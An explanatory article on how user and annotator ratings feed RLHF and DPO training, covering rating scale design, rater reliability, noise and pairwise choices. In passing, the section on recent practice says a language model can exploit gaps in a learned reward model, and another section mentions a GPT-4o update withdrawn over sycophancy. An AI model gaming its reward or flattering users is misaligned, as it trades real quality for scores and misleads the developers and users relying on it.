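# User ratings of AI outputs as a training signal: rating scales, reliability and noise

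## How a person's score becomes part of a model's training

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. This stage, called pre-training, produces a fluent model with no particular tendency to answer questions well, since the text contains both good and bad answers. In a second stage, post-training, developers push the model towards useful and safe answers. To do this they need some measure of how good an answer is, which they can get by asking people. People can give a rating, which is a score for a single answer, such as a thumbs up or 4 out of 5. They can also make a pairwise choice, in which they pick the better of two answers and sometimes say whether it is "slightly" or "much" better. Training then makes answers of the favoured kind more likely. The best-known procedure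 for this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

These scores are imperfect measurements. The same person may give the same answer a 4 on Monday and a 2 on Friday, and unless someone checks, both scores are used in training as if they were accurate. How much this matters depends on what happens to the scores afterwards.

### From a 4 out of 5 to a change in the model

Suppose a person reads a chatbot's explanation of a tax rule and gives it 4 out of 5. Companies publish little about what they do with such scores, but in *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) at the chipmaker NVIDIA released a set of ratings and their method for training on them. They took most of their prompts (the requests people type) from conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to share, and obtained two answers to each. About 1,000 paid raters in the United States scored the answers from 0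 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. On that scale, the tax answer's 4 out of 5 would be a 3. At least three people rated every answer, and two more were added when the helpfulness scores differed by more than two points.

Filtering removed about half of the annotations that Wang and colleagues collected, leaving 21,362 rated answers. For each answer, they kept the three annotations that agreed most closely. Their vendor discarded the work of raters who often differed from the rest, and a final filter removed answers whose helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points.

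The raters' scores were used to train a reward model, which learns from human judgments to predict how good an output is. This one was a language model with an extra layer that outputs five numbers, one for each quality the raters had scored. Training adjusted the model until its numbers came close to the raters' scores. It could then score any answer to any prompt, including answers nobody had read.

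Reinforcement learning is the last step. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Wang and colleagues combined the reward model's predictions into one score by adding 0.65 times helpfulness, 0.8 times correctness and 0.45 times coherence. The developers, not the raters, decided that a point of correctness would count for more than a point of helpfulness. They also penalized the language model for drifting far from its starting point, because without such a penalty a model can start giving odd answers that the reward model overrates.

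Reinforcement learning raised the model's result on a conversation test from 7.96 to 8.13 out of 10, but its result on a multiple-choice truthfulness test fell from 0.60 to 0.56. Wang and colleagues suspect the drop occurred because the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions.

A score of 4 out of 5 on a tax answer affects the language model indirectly. It shifts the reward model's predictions for every answer that resembles the tax answer, and those predictions guide the language model's training. A mistaken score also shifts the predictions for similar answers.

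### Pairwise choices and the Bradley–Terry formula

According to Lambert in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, almost everyone trains on pairwise choices instead of scores like the 4, and keeps ratings as supplementary data. Developers can still train on ratings by converting them into pairs. If one answer to the tax question has a 4 and another has a 2, the dataset records the first as "chosen" and the second as "rejected", but not the size of the gap. Wang and colleagues converted ratings this way for a separate experiment and had to discard every pair with equal helpfulness scores, which left 7,221 of roughly 10,000 pairs.

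Other developers collect comparisons from the start. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, which set the pattern for later chatbots. OpenAI had a team of about 40 contractors rank four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

To get from choices to scores, developers use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the probability of preferring one answer rises with the difference between the two scores:

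P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Here z is the difference between the two answers' scores. When the scores are equal, z is 0 and the probability is one half. If answer A has a hidden score of 1.5 and answer B has 0.5, the difference is 1 and σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, so raters should pick A about 73 times in 100. With a difference of 3, they should pick it about 95 times in 100.

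The hidden scores can't be observed, so the reward model starts with guesses, and training adjusts them to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In the example, the adjustment to the gap between the scores is proportional to 0.27 (1 − 0.73) if the rater picks A and to 0.73 if the rater picks B. The unexpected choice, B, therefore changes the gap nearly three times as much as the expected one, whether the rater noticed a real flaw in A or clicked the wrong button.

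This formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to both changes nothing, so, as Wang and colleagues point out, a 4 on one prompt need not mean a better answer than a 2 on another. The formula also accounts for disagreement among raters in only one way, as a sign that the answers are close in quality. A 73 to 27 split therefore produces fairly close scores, even if it arose because a quarter of the raters misread the question.

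Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on pairwise choices without a separate reward model. An answer's hidden score is how much more probable the answer is under the current model than under the starting model, measured on a logarithmic scale, and DPO puts this score into the Bradley–Terry formula (*Direct Preference Optimization*, 2023; *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025). Omitting the reward model makes training simpler, but DPO still depends on the same recorded choices.

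### Paid annotators and users

The person who scored the tax answer might be a paid annotator or a user who asked the question because their tax return was due. Even if both give the answer a 4, they are doing rather different jobs.

Annotators follow written guidelines. Ouyang and colleagues chose theirs with a screening test, trained them and answered their questions in a shared chat room. They had annotators put helpfulness to the user first when rating outputs for training, then truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A developer cannot direct users like that. But annotators have to guess what the writer of a prompt wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they may guess wrong. Wang and colleagues removed prompts that contained code or were not in English, because their annotators could not judge the answers.

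Users know what they meant to ask for, and someone who asked for code can run it to see whether it works. They also bring up subjects that a developer would never think to commission. Their ratings cost the developer little, whereas Lambert puts a typical contract for human data at around $500,000, with much of the first batches thrown away. But users don't share a guideline for rating. One may give a thumbs down to a false statement and another to a justified refusal, and a person who had to ask about a tax rule often can't easily tell whether the answer is right.

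Developers collect ratings from both workers on data platforms and users. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the workers choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. A company can hardly leave the last two tasks to users who happen to give feedback. Under Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, chats that users report through thumbs and feedback buttons may be used in training. When a user presses a thumb, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years, and it separates the feedback from the user's ID before using it. At OpenAI, whether users like the answers is one of several reward signals, alongside correctness and safety, and the company sets the weights. OpenAI described this process in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explains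 why it withdrew a GPT-4o update that had added thumbs data as a signal.

Lambert lists as an open question whether judgments made at work carry over to end users. Ouyang and colleagues tested how well judgments transfer between annotators. They split their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the left-out group's choices with 69.6 percent accuracy, compared with 72.4 percent for the groups they were trained on. The drop is small, but all five groups had passed the same screening and read the same instructions, unlike end users.

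### What a score measures

A simple measurement model helps to sort out what can go wrong with a score:

observed score = settled opinion + systematic error + random error

The rater might give the tax answer a 4 even though their settled opinion of it is a 3. Its neat headings reliably add 0.6 to this rater's scores without making the explanation any better, and a good mood today adds another 0.4. On another day, mood might subtract 0.4. Over many repetitions, the effect of mood averages out but the effect of the headings does not, so the average settles at 3.6. If the random part of a score is typically 0.8 points, the average of 16 independent scores has a typical random error of only 0.2, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of scores. Averaging does not reduce the 0.6, so a reward model trained on a great many such scores would learn to give higher rewards to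 answers with headings.

A score is reliable if the same person would give it again to the same answer, and valid if it measures what the developer meant to measure. A score that is mostly random can hardly be valid, but a perfectly repeatable one can still be invalid. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of the word "helpful", which one annotator takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each may apply the same reading every time and so pass any test of consistency. If the developer meant "actionable", the first two are measuring something else, and having them rate the same answers again will not reveal it. Detecting the problem requires asking the annotators how they understood the word, or comparing how groups of raters respond to the same items.

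The equation also assumes that people have a settled opinion to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that this is always true, especially for questions about values, because people will answer questions on which they have no view. They accept the assumption for many ordinary tasks, such as telling a clearly better answer from a clearly worse one.

Differences between raters need separate treatment because they can reflect taste rather than error. Suppose one rater wants a two-line answer and gives the tax explanation a 2, while another wants the full reasoning and gives it a 5. If both understood the question as intended and would give the same scores next week, neither has made an error, and the average of 3.5 describes neither opinion. Wang and colleagues ran into this problem when they cleaned their data. They measured agreement between raters on helpfulness with Cohen's kappa, which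 is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. It rose from 0.465 to 0.706 as they clarified the guidelines and discarded poor work, and then to 0.791 when they removed the answers on which raters remained far apart. Some of the disagreement they removed in that last step may have been taste. They acknowledge this, and it is partly why they set the cut-off at two points.

Whether a developer should remove disagreement among raters depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes annotators who apply the designers' standards on their behalf, those who provide evidence about facts or public opinion, and those who have a say in their own right as representatives of the population. When annotators are meant to apply the designers' standards, any departure from those standards is a mistake that a majority vote can correct. But if the aim is to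 learn what a community finds offensive, a 60 to 40 split is the finding, and a majority vote would discard that information.

### Where human scores still count in 2026

Training on mathematics and programming tasks often doesn't need human ratings. A program compares the answer with the known solution, or runs the code against tests, and always gives the same output the same score. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to post-training from November, advises developers to make tasks checkable whenever they can, partly because a language model can exploit gaps in a learned reward model more easily than gaps in a program's checks. It acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly cannot be checked this way.

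For tasks with no automatic check, rubrics are now an alternative to human choices. A rubric is a list of criteria that a grader, often itself a language model, uses to mark an answer. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision for these tasks, and cites work in which models trained with rubrics followed instructions better than models trained with preference-based rewards. Training an AI judge still requires ratings of single outputs or comparisons of two, as *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains. These can come from people or from another model, so a human score may now reach the final model through one or two intermediate models.

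Ghafouri and colleagues maintain that preferences remain central to safety training, personalization and evaluation. Their argument would matter less if this were false, but company documents also support the claim. Anthropic's current notice on model training lists "feedback and ratings from people" alongside Constitutional AI, its method of training a model on written principles. Its July 2026 summary for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning but doesn't separate human from AI judgments. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that interactions with ChatGPT may be used in training but doesn't mention ratings. Outsiders can tell that Anthropic still uses human ratings, but not how much those ratings affect training.

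The use of ratings in evaluation is easier to see from outside. Before releasing an update, OpenAI tries it on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side preferences, so users' scores can influence which model the public gets even if no reward model is trained on them. Other companies buy such comparisons. Lambert reports that Arena, which runs a public leaderboard based on visitors' pairwise choices, reached annualized revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within about eight months of starting to sell these tests to businesses.

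## Designing the scale: number of points, labels and sliders

A developer designing a rating scale has to decide how many points it has, what each point means and whether raters may decline to answer. If the scale is too coarse to record a difference between two answers, later training cannot recover that difference. A very fine scale records differences that the rater never felt.

### What each format records

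A thumbs rating records whether a user rated an answer up or down, but not how strongly they felt. A thumbs up for a passable answer is stored the same way as one for an excellent answer. If a user ignores both buttons, the developer can't tell whether they were satisfied, indifferent or already gone.

A Likert-type scale offers a few ordered points, usually five or seven, often with a word for each. The developer stores each rating as a whole number, which loses differences smaller than one point and the size of the steps between points. A rater may feel that a 4 is far above a 3 and only slightly below a 5, but training on the numbers treats both steps as equal. Some raters also leave part of the scale unused. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), an Italian annotator never gave five stars, even to descriptions written by people.

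A slider, which survey researchers call a visual analogue scale, is a line with a word at each end. The rater moves a marker along it, and the software stores the position, typically as a number up to 100. Rounding barely changes the position the rater chose, but the stored number looks more exact than the rater's judgment, since few people could explain why an answer about taxes deserves a 71 rather than a 73.

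Magnitude estimation has no top score, so a rater can always score a new answer above the best one so far. The rater sees a reference answer with a fixed number, say 100, and scores other answers in proportion, giving 200 to one that seems twice as good and 50 to one that seems half as good. However, a stored 200 can be interpreted only relative to the reference answer and that rater's idea of "twice as good".

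### Ten opinions on three scales

Suppose one rater reads ten answers to tax questions. The table gives the rater's settled opinion of each answer on a scale from 1 to 100, although nobody can observe that opinion directly. The rater's impression on the day differs from it by a few points, and the slider records that impression. The last two columns convert the slider score to a five-point rating with equal bands (1–20 becomes 1, 21–40 becomes 2, and so on) and to a thumbs up for scores above 50 or a thumbs down otherwise.

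| Answer | Settled opinion | Slider | Five points | Thumb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 17 | 1 | down |
| B | 28 | 22 | 2 | down |
| C | 38 | 44 | 3 | down |
| D | 45 | 43 | 3 | down |
| E | 52 | 45 | 3 | down |
| F | 57 | 59 | 3 | up |
| G | 70 | 77 | 4 | up |
| H | 70 | 65 | 4 | up |
| I | 83 | 87 | 5 | up |
| J | 96 | 93 | 5 | up |

The typical error here is 5 points, so two scorings of the same answer would differ by 5 or 6 points on average. That is realistic for careful raters. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators scored some translations twice from 0 to 100, and the two scores differed by 5.5 to 5.9 points in a small trial and by 8 to 14 in a larger one. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two texts twice on a five-point scale, and their ratings changed by an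 average of 0.21 to 0.33 points, equivalent to roughly 4 to 7 points out of 100.

Thumbs don't show some large differences in the rater's opinion. F and J both get a thumbs up although they are 39 points apart, while E and F get opposite thumbs although they are only 5 points apart. E's thumbs down is also wrong, because the rater's settled opinion of it is slightly favourable, at 52, and a 7-point error reversed the rating. Ten answers make 45 pairs, and thumbs leave 20 of them tied, which makes those pairs useless for training on pairs.

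The five-point scale leaves only eight of the 45 pairs tied and puts the other 37 in the right order. Six of the ties are among C, D, E and F, which all get a 3 although the rater's opinions of them range from 38 to 57. The slider produces no ties and gets 43 pairs right, but it reverses C and D, and it puts G 12 points above H although the rater thinks equally well of both.

The gap between G and H is pure error, and its size is not unusual. When each score has a typical error of 5, the difference between two scores has a typical error of 5 × √2, or about 7. Two equally good outputs will therefore score within about 14 points of each other in 19 cases out of 20. If the developer treats any gap smaller than 14 as a tie, the slider separates 37 pairs, the same number as the five-point scale. Without a cut-off, the reward model is trained to score G above H.

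Raters have preferences that a five-point scale does not record. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to score two answers on HelpSteer2's five-point scale and then to choose between them. Among pairs with equal helpfulness scores, 45.5 percent still showed a consistent preference for one answer. Part of that figure must be due to chance, because annotators could not call two valid answers equally good, and three people choosing at random would all pick the same answer a quarter of the time.

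A short calculation shows where extra points stop helping. If opinions are spread evenly, rounding to steps of width w adds a typical error of w/√12, which combines with the rater's own error of 5:

total error = √(5² + w²/12)

On a 100-point range, this comes to 15.3 for a two-point scale, 7.6 for five points, 6.5 for seven, 5.8 for ten and 5.0 for a hundred. Seven or ten points are enough for most of the improvement. A less consistent rater would need fewer, because rounding matters less when the rater's own error is large.

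### How many points raters can use

The calculation assumes that people are equally consistent on every scale. Preston and Colman (2000) tested this in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*. They asked 149 people, mostly students at the University of Leicester, to rate a shop or restaurant they had visited. Everyone rated the same five features, such as promptness of service, on scales with every number of points from 2 to 11 and on a 101-point scale, in random order. One to three weeks later, 129 of them repeated the questionnaire, which measured test-retest reliability, or how closely a person's scores agree on two occasions.

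Reliability, where 1 would be perfect agreement, was 0.88 for two points, 0.86 for three, 0.91 for five, 0.93 for seven and 0.94 for eight and nine, then fell to 0.90 for 101 points. The rise from two points to seven and the fall from nine to 101 were statistically significant. The difference between five and seven was not, so these data only weakly support Preston and Colman's conclusion that five-point scales are less justified than seven-point ones. The drop at 101 points may have little to do with sliders, because respondents circled a printed number on the shorter scales but had to think of a number and write it down on the longest.

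Respondents also rated the scales themselves from 0 to 100. They gave the two-point scale 86.6 for being quick to use and 17.8 for letting them express their feelings adequately, compared with 70.6 and 79.3 for the 101-point scale. A developer who offers thumbs up or down loses most of what users could express and gains a modest amount of speed, although that speed may determine whether a busy user answers at all.

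In *Does the number of response options matter?*, 1,358 undergraduates each completed a personality questionnaire in one randomly assigned format, because people who answer the same questions eleven times in a row may remember or copy their earlier answers. Scales with two to five options measured less precisely than longer ones, but this pattern did not hold for how well the scores tracked outside criteria. For scales that run from dislike to like, *Optimal Design of Branching Questions to Measure Bipolar Constructs* (Malhotra, Krosnick and Thomas, 2009) found seven points more accurate than three, five or nine.

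Evidence on machine-generated text and related tasks suggests even smaller differences among the longer scales. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students scored 150 items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items and not from raters or error. For the average of all 12 students, it was 0.957, 0.941 and 0.953. Averaging 12 people's scores raises reliability on any scale, and these figures imply about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63 for a single student. Neither set rises or falls steadily with the length of the scale. The students could give fractional scores on every scale, such as 3.7 out of 5, so the experiment compared ranges of numbers and doesn't show how many distinct answers people need.

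The students' average scores agreed best with those of six language models on the 0–5 scale (an ICC of 0.853, against 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100). This agreement matters to developers who use people to check an AI judge, but it is separate from how reliable the students' own ratings are.

*Baby Bear* (2024) compared three formats for rating the sentiment of reviews: a slider, a visual analogue scale (treated as distinct from the slider), and a scale with ordered points. The slider and the ordered points gave the most consistent results, and the slider was the fastest. Moving from two points to five or seven has clear support, but the choice between seven points and a slider can depend on how the developer will use the scores.

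### PRISM's slider and written labels

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, chose a slider to capture how much people's views differ. Their 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, wrote their own prompts, including some on values and controversial subjects. Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation, with two new answers to rate at each turn. This produced 68,371 scored answers in 8,011 conversations.

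The software stored each position as a number from 1 to 100 but never displayed it. The researchers wanted to avoid anchoring, where a participant who sees that the last answer got a 74 may place the next one by comparison with that number. They also limited the models to about 50 words per answer so that length would not drive the scores.

Kirk and colleagues also chose the slider because it records how strongly someone prefers one answer, and because researchers can later derive a ranking from scores but not scores from a ranking. They acknowledge that placing a marker takes more thought than picking a winner, which adds error, and that one person's 70 is hard to compare with another's. Participants had no guideline for what a good answer was, so they applied their own standards, whereas HelpSteer2's annotators applied NVIDIA's standards on a five-point scale.

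Labels can make scores more comparable. When only the ends of a scale have labels, survey researchers advise using fixed reference points, such as "completely dissatisfied" instead of "dissatisfied". The label "perfect" on PRISM's slider fits this advice better than "good" would, but each participant must decide what the middle of the slider means.

The 2026 interface that Zouhar and colleagues designed for rating translations keeps a scale of 0 to 100 percent but allows only steps of 5, and it describes five bands by the work a translation still needs. A translation rated 65 to 80 needs light proofreading, while one rated 45 to 60 is usable only after substantial revision. In a small trial, the average gap between two translators' scores fell from 15.9 points under the older method to 13.4. The gap between one translator's own repeated scores fell from 5.9 to 5.5, which is within the margin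 of error. The descriptions may have mainly taught translators to use the same numbers for the same quality, which would fit these results. But the new version also had clearer guidelines, a tutorial and colour-coded steps, so the trial can't isolate the effect of the labels. Translators took about 11 percent longer per passage with the new interface.

Raters often disagree even when they have detailed scoring descriptions. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), pairs of Korean-speaking annotators scored model answers from 1 to 5 after half an hour of training, with a rubric and an example answer worth a 5. They gave the same score 52.2 percent of the time and scores one point apart 30.7 percent of the time.

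A redesign can also lower agreement between annotators. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) gave six trained annotators at Google a more readable interface with a highlighting tool, and asked them to rank as many good summaries as they liked instead of picking the best of five. Agreement, measured by kappa, fell from 0.59 to 0.46. It recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 documents, so unfamiliarity explains some of the fall, and the harder task may explain the rest.

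### Midpoints and "don't know"

On a five-point scale, one rater may give an answer a 3 because it is mediocre, another because half of it is excellent and half is wrong, and a third because deciding is too much trouble. Developers can remove the midpoint by using an even number of points, but people who really are neutral then have to lean one way. In Preston and Colman's data, having a midpoint made no visible difference to reliability, which was 0.92 for six points, 0.93 for seven and 0.94 for eight.

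Malhotra and colleagues recommend splitting the rating into two questions. The rater first chooses between like, dislike and neither, and anyone who chooses like or dislike then picks one of three degrees of strength. This gives a seven-point scale in two easy steps. They also advise against pressing people who chose a clearly labelled midpoint to say which way they lean. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, by contrast, ruled out ties when they collected pairwise choices, to stop annotators from avoiding a decision and make them look for small differences.

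The numbers on a scale can change what its midpoint means. A scale from −5 to 5 suggests a neutral zero between bad and good, which makes little sense for a quality such as toxicity that runs from absent to extreme. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), language models scored the same texts on different scales. On scales with negative numbers, the models appeared to treat 0 as "not toxic", and they put substantially more texts in the high-toxicity category than on scales without negative numbers. The paper recommends that the lowest point on such scales mean the quality is absent. Because the raters were models, the size of the effect in people is unknown, but people face the same ambiguity.

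A midpoint is a poor substitute for "don't know" or "not applicable". A participant who asked a chatbot for a poem may have no view on whether it was factual, and any number they gave would enter the data as an opinion. PRISM offered an N/A option for its questions about specific qualities. The annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* could skip a task or mark both answers as invalid, yet under 10 percent of the samples ended up with fewer than three usable judgments.

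### Magnitude estimation

In *RankME*, Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018) reported one well-known test of the open-ended format in language generation. They took 100 outputs from each of three systems that turn structured data into sentences, and had three crowd workers score each output for naturalness, informativeness and overall quality. They compared a six-point scale, ordinary magnitude estimation against a reference sentence, and a new method, RankME, in which workers used magnitude estimation to score the systems' outputs relative to one another.

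When workers judged one quality at a time, the ICC for overall quality was 0.41 on the six-point scale, 0.60 with magnitude estimation and 0.68 with RankME. For naturalness it was 0.12, 0.27 and 0.42. Informativeness hardly changed (0.78, 0.79 and 0.82), presumably because workers could check a sentence against the data it was supposed to express. When workers judged all three qualities in one task, the six-point scale had the highest ICC for informativeness (0.93, against 0.59 with magnitude estimation and 0.72 with RankME), and no method got above 0.22 for naturalness or overall quality. The advantage of magnitude estimation therefore depended on whether workers judged the qualities separately.

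It is also unclear which part of the method helped. Magnitude estimation removes the scale's upper limit and gives the worker something to compare with, and RankME adds more comparison. The translation experiment by Zouhar and colleagues suggests that comparison helps on its own. When they kept a scale with fixed ends but showed three translations on a screen instead of one, the average gap between two translators' scores fell from 20.0 points to 17.0. The translators' agreement with their own earlier scores did not improve.

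RankME also proved practical on a larger scale. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes how the organizers of a 2017 competition used it to rank 20 systems and a baseline by showing workers five outputs at a time. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a related idea. In that study, 530 returning PRISM participants talked to four models, ranked the conversations, rated them on sliders from 0 to 100 and stated the most they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription to each model. Money has no top score either, and its unit is familiar to everyone, unlike "twice as good". But a participant's answer also depends on income, which varies a great deal across 52 countries.

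### One overall score or several

A single overall score leaves the rater to decide how much accuracy, tone and length count. Separate scores let the developer set these weights, as NVIDIA did when it weighted correctness above helpfulness, and they show what is wrong with a poor answer. PRISM collected both kinds. Raters gave each answer one score and, after the conversation, used a slider for each of several statements such as "The response was well-written".

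Asking raters more questions may not yield more information, because an overall impression can influence every answer. When Novikova and colleagues asked about everything in one task, six-point scores for naturalness and quality correlated at 0.54. When they asked about each quality separately, and hid the source data from workers judging naturalness, the correlation dropped to −0.01. Separate tasks keep the ratings of each quality distinct but multiply the cost. The extra scores may not improve the reward model either. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score, a model trained only on HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores got 93.0 percent and one trained on all five qualities got 92.4 percent.

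Raters also don't always answer narrow questions more consistently. The audio-description annotators repeated their own overall ratings well, with a kappa of 0.72 for the Italian annotator and 0.80 for the German one. They were about as consistent when marking ungrammatical text (0.56 to 0.72), but barely better than chance when marking a "contextual gap" (0.04). Splitting up a score helps most when each part refers to something the rater can point to. *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) found a 62.2 percent rate of extreme disagreement, defined as a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale, when annotators scored whole images for visual flaws. The rate was significantly lower when they painted over the flawed areas instead.

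## Rating one answer or choosing between two

A rater who can't decide whether an explanation of a tax rule deserves a 3 or a 4 may still see at once that it is better than another explanation. Pairwise choices are attractive mainly because the rater doesn't need to know what a 4 means. However, the developer learns only which answer the rater preferred, not how good either one is.

### The same experts using both formats

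*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats by having the same people use both on the same items, which were 150 Chinese paintings rather than model outputs. The judges were 15 specialists from fine-arts academies, five each for flower-and-bird, landscape and figure painting. Each specialist scored the 50 paintings in their category from 1 to 5 on overall quality and on four narrower qualities, such as composition. After a two-day break, each compared 612 pairs of the same paintings, picking the better one or a tie on each quality. This produced 3,750 ratings and 45,900 choices.

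The experts used the five-point scale very differently. Their mean scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and 1s and 5s made up between 10 and 81 percent of each expert's scores. Some of this may reflect the paintings, since each group of five experts saw a different category. But the experts still did not share a common scale, even though all of them had studied reference paintings for the score levels and could look at them again while rating. Choosing between two paintings left less room for personal habits but did not remove them, as one expert never called a tie and another called one for about a quarter of the pairs.

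Zhao and colleagues found that experts agreed more when choosing between two paintings than when rating each one. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all experts rank the items identically and 0 when their rankings have nothing in common, was 0.795 for choices and 0.697 for ratings. This comparison favours choices, because each expert judged a painting in about 24 pairs but rated it only once per quality. Converting each expert's ratings into choices on the same 612 pairs gives a fairer comparison. All five experts agreed on 28.7 percent of pairs when their ratings were converted, compared with 42.4 percent when they chose directly. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.306 for the converted ratings and 0.373 for the direct choices. Choices still had a modest advantage, though a finer rating scale might have narrowed it, since two paintings with the same score counted as a tie.

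Choices also took about 108 hours of expert time, against 7 for ratings. The experts spent only slightly longer on a pair than on a single painting, but they had to judge 9,180 pairs and only 750 single paintings. The extra time could have been used to collect ratings from more people. One expert's choices took about seven hours and gave a ranking that correlated at 0.860 with the ranking from all five experts' choices. Ratings from three experts took less than an hour and a half in total and correlated at 0.910 with the ranking from all five experts' ratings. The two correlations use different reference rankings, so they are only roughly comparable. When Zhao and colleagues used a model's judgments in place of the experts', the ranking settled well before 612 pairs, so fewer pairs would probably have given nearly the same ranking.

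Rating and choosing differ little in effort for chatbot training, because many datasets have only two answers to each prompt. For each of those prompts, the developer needs either two ratings or one choice.

### When ratings and choices contradict each other

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had crowd workers rate 1,000 model answers from 1 to 7, and had others choose between the same answers in 500 pairs, with "equal" as an option. They turned the ratings into choices by comparing the scores of the two answers in each pair. The two formats gave different results for 59 percent of the pairs.

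Most of this disagreement involved ties. In 45 percent of the pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. Ties were common in the ratings, partly because about 80 percent of the answers scored above the midpoint. The formats picked opposite winners in only 14 percent of all pairs. Still, that is a third of the pairs for which both formats picked a winner, and choosing winners at random would have led to opposite winners in half of them.

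The change of format may not be the main reason ratings and choices contradicted each other. Thirteen workers rated answers and 13 others chose between them, so the contradictions also include ordinary disagreement between people. Among those who chose, one worker's choice matched the majority of three others only 62.7 percent of the time, counting half a match when just one side called a tie. Bansal and colleagues also collected scores for both answers side by side, and these contradicted the separately collected scores in 58 percent of 500 comparisons, about as often as ratings contradicted choices.

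Seeing two answers together may change what people pay attention to. When Bansal and colleagues asked workers for their reasons, those who compared one pair of answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull. Those who rated the same answers separately marked the dense one down for its density and for not following the instructions. A developer who wants instructions followed would prefer the separate ratings, but one example can't show how often this happens.

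Differences of taste remain when people choose between two answers instead of rating one. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports 31,250 human judgments on prompts with no single right answer, such as a request for a metaphor about time. The judgments were 25 ratings from 1 to 5 for each of 750 answers, and 25 choices for each of 500 pairs. People often disagreed widely in both formats, and for some pairs the judgments were spread almost evenly over all the options. With three raters per item, which is common, a developer could easily mistake such a split for a clear preference.

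Jiang and colleagues then compared the human judgments with the scores of existing reward models. In both formats, the scores matched the judgments less closely when answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them. Part of the drop for similar answers is expected, because a correlation falls when there is less variation to predict. But the drop also means that reward models are least trustworthy when answers are close in quality, where a developer might hope a better format would help.

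### A strict rater and a lenient one

Differences in strictness do the most damage when different people rate the answers that a developer wants to compare. Suppose answer A to a tax question is better than answer B, and two raters would both say so. One is strict and the other lenient:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rater | **3** | 2 |
| Lenient rater | 5 | **4** |

The strict rater happened to get A and the lenient rater B, so the developer collects only the scores in bold. In the pooled data, B scores 4 and A scores 3. If the developer turns these scores into a pair, the dataset records a preference for B that neither rater holds.

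A common remedy is to standardize each rater's scores by subtracting the rater's mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely their scores spread. If the strict rater gave five answers 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3, where the 3 is for A, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.63, so A's standardized score is (3 − 2) / 0.63, or about 1.6. If the lenient rater gave 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5, where one of the 4s is for B, the mean is 4 and B's standardized score is 0. A now correctly ranks above B, despite B's higher raw score.

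But the same ten scores could also occur if the raters are equally strict and the second one happened to rate answers from a much better model. Then B really is better than A, and standardizing reverses a correct result. The scores alone are not enough to tell which case is true, so the developer has to know that the answers were assigned at random, or have both raters score some of the same answers.

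Standardizing also discards the overall level of a rater's scores. If a rater sees only terrible answers and gives them 1s and 2s, the 2s become positive scores, just like the 5s of someone who saw only good answers. Dividing by the standard deviation also treats every rater's opinions as equally strong. If one rater gives 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4, the 4 becomes 2.0, but if another gives 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the 5 becomes only 1.4. This division is impossible for a user who has given only one thumbs-up or thumbs-down, because a single rating has no spread.

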